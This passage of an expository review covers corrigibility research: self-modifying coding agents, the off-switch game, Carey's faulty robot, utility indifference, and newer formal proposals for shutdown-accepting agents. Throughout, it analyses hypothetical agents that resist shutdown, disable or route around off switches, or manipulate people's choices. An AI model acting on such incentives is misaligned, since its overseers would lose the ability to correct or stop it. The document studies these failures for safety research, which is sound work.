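A language model agent also includes code that supplies the model's instructions and tools and stores its notes. An agent can rewrite this code without changing the model's weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to do this for programming tasks. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

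The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each iteration, it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, so the system discards agents that have lost the ability to change themselves.

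After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The gains carried over when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

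The archive protects the system from bad edits. The best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored lower than their parents, but later versions recovered. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a poor edit made later improvements harder.

Several related systems change other parts of the agent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole family lines of agents perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot. An agent that breaks this procedure may need a working copy from outside to recover.

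| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | How people can reverse a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights, through training text and some settings | Gradient descent, reward and questions | Remove the adapter or reload the old weights |
| SCoL | Weights in the layers it selects | Training procedure and reward | Reload an earlier copy |
| SelfWrite | Weights, directly | Editing tools, size limits and hidden test | Undo the stored edit or reload an earlier copy |
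| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and other code | The model's weights, archive and benchmark | Return to any archived version |

In all four cases, people can also retrain the underlying model if they have access to its weights. Model collapse may be harder to reverse. An old copy of the weights restores one model, but if nobody kept the human-written data, later models have nothing better to train on.

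### Whether any of this is a loss of correctability

None of these experiments demonstrates a loss of correctability, because none measured how well a model responds to a fixed amount of corrective training before and after its edits. The SEAL and SCoL results show forgetting, and the collapse experiments show narrowing. The SEAL model's low accuracy right after each edit may be an early sign of something worse than forgetting, but it could also reflect general damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new language model from scratch in every round, so repeated rounds could not have reduced a model's ability to learn from real text.

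The nine-billion-parameter model cut its own accuracy to zero, but Fan and colleagues don't report trying to retrain it. The programming model that fell to nearly zero may now get too few rewards to recover through reinforcement learning, but training it on labelled examples might still work. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes its model's weights, so the model remains as easy to retrain as before.

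*When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites evidence that the experience an agent accumulates can weaken its safety behaviour, and that an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually loses its safety training. Such agents have a greater need for correction, but this evidence doesn't show that they would be harder to correct.

The gates in these systems would probably not detect that a model had become harder to correct. SelfWrite's gate measures accuracy in mathematics, STABLE's measures forgetting, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's measures programming. An edit that improved a model's mathematics but made it respond less to later corrections would pass SelfWrite's gate. Developers could catch such an edit by running the corrective-batch test that Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose on a copy of the model before and after each edit.

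## Agents that learn what people want and accept correction

The tea-making robot would disconnect the switch that changes its goal. An agent that is unsure what people want should instead accept correction without being forced to, because people's orders are evidence of what they want. Much of the theory of correctable agents builds on this idea. But such an agent interprets every order using a prior and a model that people wrote, which may contain mistakes.

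### Learning a goal from a person

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that the person values coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with this approach. The first is that a robot given the inferred reward function could start to value coffee for itself, which it shouldn't. The second is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who stops to explain the machine.

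Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over it and learns from what the person does. Because they share the reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

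In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The true value of θ is 0.49, but the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the two are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

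### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to the action being worth 4 and 30% to it being worth −6. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If the person knows the true value and never makes mistakes, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the person will stop the action whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 1.8 in expected value by leaving its off switch alone.

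With such a person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem, with the person's decision as the free information. If the person pressed the switch at random, the decision would carry no information and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

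An order from someone who sometimes makes mistakes is still evidence about whether an action is good. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, an order to stop is nine times as likely when the action is bad as when it is good. The order changes the odds that the action is good from 7 to 3 in favour to 7 to 27, a probability of about 21%. The action's expected value falls to about −3.9, so the robot has no reason to override the order.

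The less sure the robot is that its action is good, the more human error it tolerates. If the person errs with probability q, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6q, which beats acting at once if q is below 39%. If the robot later becomes 99% sure that the action is worth 4, the limit falls to about 1.5%. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass anyone it thinks could stop it by mistake. This can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot applies the same rule to adults whenever it is confident enough.

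### Private information and longer games

The person in the original game knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code suits one version or the other, with all four combinations equally likely. Only the person knows the version, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it wrote. Running the code has these payoffs:

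| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The person can then infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

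If the assistant could pass on everything it knows, the person could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result depends on the robot losing nothing by asking. The result also depends on the length of the game. Suppose a person rejects a robot's first plan and tells it to shut down, but 99 rounds remain. If the robot sees a 10% chance that another plan would be worth 1 per round, staying on to propose that plan is worth up to 9.9, while shutting down is worth nothing. The robot accepts that the first plan was bad but still refuses to switch off, so it has high correctability without corrigibility.

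### Carey's faulty robot

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of rewards. The person's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ (2 if θ = 0, −50 if θ = 1). The person recommends one of them, and the robot treats the recommendation as evidence about θ. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

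The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. Evidence about θ can't change this choice, and proof that θ is 1 would only make the robot value the risky action more. The error does harm when θ is 1, which happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of games. The person loses 50 in each of those games, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 95%, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so the person would do better not to play.

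Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, which is worth 0, before the risky action is complete. The order makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects continuing to be worth at least 2.

Hard-coding the robot to always shut down on command, whatever it calculates, works better. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9.

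This protection disappears if the robot can reach the risky action by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes that route because it expects to lose reward if it passes the button, and the loss of 50 occurs again. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down. Both the faulty robot and the working one then shut down, and the person gets nothing from either.

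A subtler way to reward shutdown, called utility indifference, gives a robot that shuts down as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, the robot calculates this amount once it has reached the state with the button, so passing the button doesn't reduce its expected reward. If the other route is even slightly less rewarding, the robot stays on the route with the button, and the expected value is again 0.9. But if the other route brings a tiny benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the button's hardware, the faulty robot takes it, so an arbitrarily small difference in reward determines whether the design is safe.

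Carey also considers making the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes, but then its choice is undefined. If it always broke ties by deferring to the person, it would have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

These games use a convenient error, and any design can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey replies that people need an off switch precisely when something else has gone wrong, so a switch that works only if the prior, the reward model and the list of actions are all correct gives little protection. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove or evade it, and thinks the CIRL framework could probably describe such a system.

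### Fully updated deference

Even a robot without programming errors may stop deferring to people once it has learned enough about what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI trying to work out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples.

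Suppose the AI considers the two theories equally likely. It scores making the right product as 1 and making the wrong one as 0, so a guess has an expected score of 0.5. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue their own aims, and it expects the result to score 0.7 whichever theory is true. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing. But if the AI can stay on and find out which theory is true, and doing so lowers its score by only 0.02, it can expect 0.98. Its best option is then to resist shutdown, study people until it knows the answer, and make the right product.

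An AI that foresees this will resist correction from the start, before it has finished learning and even if it never expects to be certain. Yudkowsky points out that it will stop investigating once further evidence isn't worth collecting, and will then act on the average of the remaining theories.

If one of the AI's theories is true, people get nearly everything they want, and their inability to switch it off may do little harm. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will carefully learn the wrong answer and resist correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example of an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would willingly learn whether people get more satisfaction from opiates or stimulants, but it would resist any attempt to stop it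 drugging them.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, replied to this argument in exchanges that Astral Codex Ten published. He says the argument assumes an AI that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior gave every other goal probability zero. In his view, an AI with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission. It would even ask before staying on to observe, unless it was sure that observing was harmless. He adds that if the prior excluded the true goal but included one that gives people 99.9% of the benefit, they would still be far better off than without the AI.

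Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. He adds that a perfect rule would produce an AI nobody needs to correct, which is different from one that accepts correction. If the programmers left out one line, he argues, the AI would not let them put it back. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

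### Whether a sound Bayesian stays correctable

Some defenders of value learning argue that a competent Bayesian can never get into that position. It gives no possibility a probability of exactly zero, so enough evidence can always change its beliefs. If people it thought it understood suddenly tried to switch it off, it should conclude that its theories were missing something and look for new ones. About 30 bits of surprise, or odds of a billion to one, should be more than enough to prompt this. On this view, an AI too dogmatic to look for new theories would also be too bad at science to be dangerous.

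Critics reply that the zero probability comes from the prior, not from updating. Designers who write a prior over human goals can leave out the true one, and an agent can be excellent at physics and still have that gap. Bayes' rule alone cannot add the missing goal, so designers would have to add a separate procedure that searches for new theories.

Carey's faulty robot shows how much such a procedure could help. The robot assumes that people give a wrong order less than 1% of the time. It considers carrying on to be right whether θ is 0 or 1, so an order to shut down looks like a mistake either way, and the likelihood ratio is 1. In a repeated version of the game, however, five such orders in a row would have a probability of less than one in ten billion (over 33 bits of surprise) under both hypotheses. The robot's posterior would not change, but a simple check of its predictions would reveal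 that something was wrong.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a check of this kind in 2017. Their robot obeys every order for a fixed number of steps, then tests how well its model predicts those orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey constructs a robot that passes this test but represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot's model predicts those orders perfectly. After the trial period, the robot performs the bad one forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores the order to shut down.

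The defenders are therefore right that an agent's beliefs stay correctable if it has a positive prior on the truth and a correct model of how people behave. Checking its predictions would also catch some omissions. But neither gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off when it expects to learn what they want by itself, so other researchers have tried to design agents that accept correction even if their goals are wrong.

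### Utility indifference and its failures

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs safety measures or reports that they have broken, and preserves people's ability to correct it. To make the problem precise, they study an agent with a shutdown button and list five requirements for its utility function:

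- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent's expected reward is 7 if it does nothing and 9 if it gives up 1 to block the button, so it blocks the button. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would give up some reward to have someone press the button, and might misbehave on purpose to make that happen.

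Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent. Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward after a press is

shutdown reward + expected normal reward if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if someone does

where both expectations depend on what the agent did before the press. They prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't sacrifice any normal reward to make a press more or less likely. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will press. The guarantee assumes that programmers can define shutdown properly, which is difficult for an agent that is, say, halfway through constructing a building.

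An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button fails in two ways. First, if it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure the machines stop when someone presses the button, because it plans for a future in which nobody does. Second, it has no desire to preserve the switch, although Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve it, even through self-modification, among the aims of the approach.

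In the other failure, the agent arranges for its button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose it will receive a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an expected reward of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward given that the button isn't pressed would rise to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and warn that an agent unable to reach its button might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

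A version called causal indifference, which *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) credits to Taylor's work in 2016, prevents this. It evaluates each plan as if an outside intervention had set the button, whatever the coin shows. The arm then no longer makes heads look more likely, and the plan is worth 5 again. The agent also prepares for both settings of the button, so it has a reason to build machines that stop. But it has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

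### Learning that the agent cannot influence

An agent that is still learning its goal may try to influence what it learns. Suppose a robot will make whichever drink its owner asks for tomorrow, and the owner is equally likely to choose tea or coffee. The robot can make 100 cups of tea or 60 of coffee, and it earns one point for each cup of the chosen drink. If it waits for the owner to choose, its expected score is 80 points. If it can ask a leading question that makes the owner say tea, its expected score is 100. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this incentive in agents that select their own values as they learn.

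Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg defined two safeguards in 2020. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average. In the example, the probability of tea would have to stay at 50% whatever the robot did. A process is uninfluenceable if it teaches the agent only facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change, such as which drink the owner wrote on a sealed note last week. The robot can choose whether to read the note but can't affect what is on it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

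This removes the gain from manipulating the answer, but only if designers correctly specify which facts determine the goal and how evidence bears on them. It also doesn't make the agent accept shutdown. In Carey's game, the robot can't influence θ because θ is fixed before the robot acts, yet the sign error still makes the robot ignore every order. An agent learning a fixed fact about people's wishes can likewise refuse to switch off while it is still learning.

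### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a method for turning any ordinary goal into one that accepts changes. The method first lets the agent reject updates to its goal without penalty, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to avoid them another way. It then rewards each action according to the agent's own forecast of how well it would achieve the original goal if it took that action and rejected updates. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

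Suppose fetching coffee is worth 10, a person will certainly order the robot to stop, and unplugging the off switch first costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal, rejects | Original goal, accepts | New goal, rejects | New goal, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch, then fetch it | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot fetches the coffee and ignores the order to stop. If designers only took away its ability to reject orders, it would unplug the switch. Under the new goal, it fetches the coffee but accepts the order, even though stopping will prevent it from finishing, because the goal counts only the immediate reward.

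Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first update signal arrives, the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no intrinsic value on its own survival. The performance result also assumes that which goal the agent has does not affect how the world behaves, except for the chance that the goal persists. The incentive to accept updates doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, because the agent uses the same forecast to value accepting and resisting an update, and the two values differ only by the bonus.

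Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, agents had to disable a tile that sent improper shutdown commands without disabling one that sent proper commands. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained with four other methods almost never did. In the second, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour, though an agent given a large reward for accepting updates also did well. Hudson has not yet tested the method on language models.

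The main weakness resembles the one Carey found in utility indifference. Hudson notes that nothing discourages the agent from blocking updates when doing so doesn't lower its score. If dismantling the switch brought a benefit of 0.2, fetching the coffee that way would score 10.3 with the bonus, and the agent would dismantle the switch. Because it wouldn't do this to avoid updates, it would still satisfy the formal definition of corrigibility, but people would lose their switch. Engineers therefore have to ensure that interfering with the switch lowers the agent's score.

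An extension covers agents that the first agent creates. It lets the first agent reject updates to them too, and penalises the first agent for creating any that are not corrigible. Someone must then define which actions count as creating such an agent. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent can do permanent damage before an update arrives, and that people may not know what update to send.

### Designs that depend on a watchful person

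Carey and Everitt give conditions under which obedience benefits people, whatever the agent's goal or prior. The agent and anything it has built must shut down on request (obedience). The agent must ensure that the person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, given what the person knows (vigilance). Shutting the agent down must also never have a negative expected value (caution), so it can't make itself indispensable.

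An agent that meets these conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the person. Whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, the person orders a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The caution condition guarantees that stopping is worth at least zero on average.

Vigilance is the difficult part because it may require constant supervision and accurate information about the agent's plans. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as a vigilant person would consider the total effect good enough to let it continue. Carey and Everitt reported in 2023 that no known algorithm gave agents an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

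Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents what it calls the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game. The agent has five separate scores. In descending order of weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and being useful. The weights are far enough apart that usefulness can never justify a violation of the others.

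For example, let usefulness range from −1 to 1 with a weight of 1, and let waiting, truthfulness and side effects have weights of 34, 22 and 21. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting is worth 68 points more. By acting at once, the agent could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for side effects and 2 for usefulness. That totals 67, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, even if the person and the agent have different information.

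If the agent learns its scores imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in its scores and its planning, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins set by the weights. With margins of 10 each, C is 0.3, so an ε of 0.1 limits the probability to 3%. Guaranteeing that the agent also benefits people requires the vigilance and caution that Carey and Everitt describe. The agent has to ask before every task action, so a person who approves requests without reading them would undermine that guarantee.

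The guarantees over many rounds are much weaker. The theorem's conditions on the weights can hold only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one, which makes it extremely short-sighted. The bound on net benefit requires usefulness to equal its maximum possible value in every round, and even then it allows no error.

Nayebi also proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of discounted future rewards can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain class, in which the agent can rewrite its own reward. This result does not apply to Hudson's agent, because that agent gives future rewards no weight.

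If an attacker changes the agent's scores, the guarantees no longer apply. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Auditors can still efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but an agent that passes could still violate corrigibility on the next step.

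### Asking for less, or for something else

Another approach is to change the requirements. In Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an agent must only shut down when someone presses a button and not try to prevent or cause the button press. In 2025 he proposed agents that choose as though they could not affect how long they will keep operating, so they gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's decisions. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of surviving to a late stage may still give great weight to what would happen then, at the expense of results at earlier stages that it will almost certainly reach.

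*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the requirements only in specified circumstances and replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. These changes make the problem easier, but designers have to choose the right circumstances, and an agent that meets the requirements in those circumstances might still resist shutdown in others.

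*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI has no reason to resist the off switch. If it became able to escape its restrictions, it would probably use that ability to switch itself off, which would alert its developers. The proposal deliberately violates the requirement that an agent should not seek its own shutdown. The obvious danger is that the AI will threaten or deceive people to make them press the button, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem. Developers would also have to keep the switch out of the AI's reach until it had done something useful, because Carey's working robot, when offered a large reward for shutting down, did so without achieving anything.
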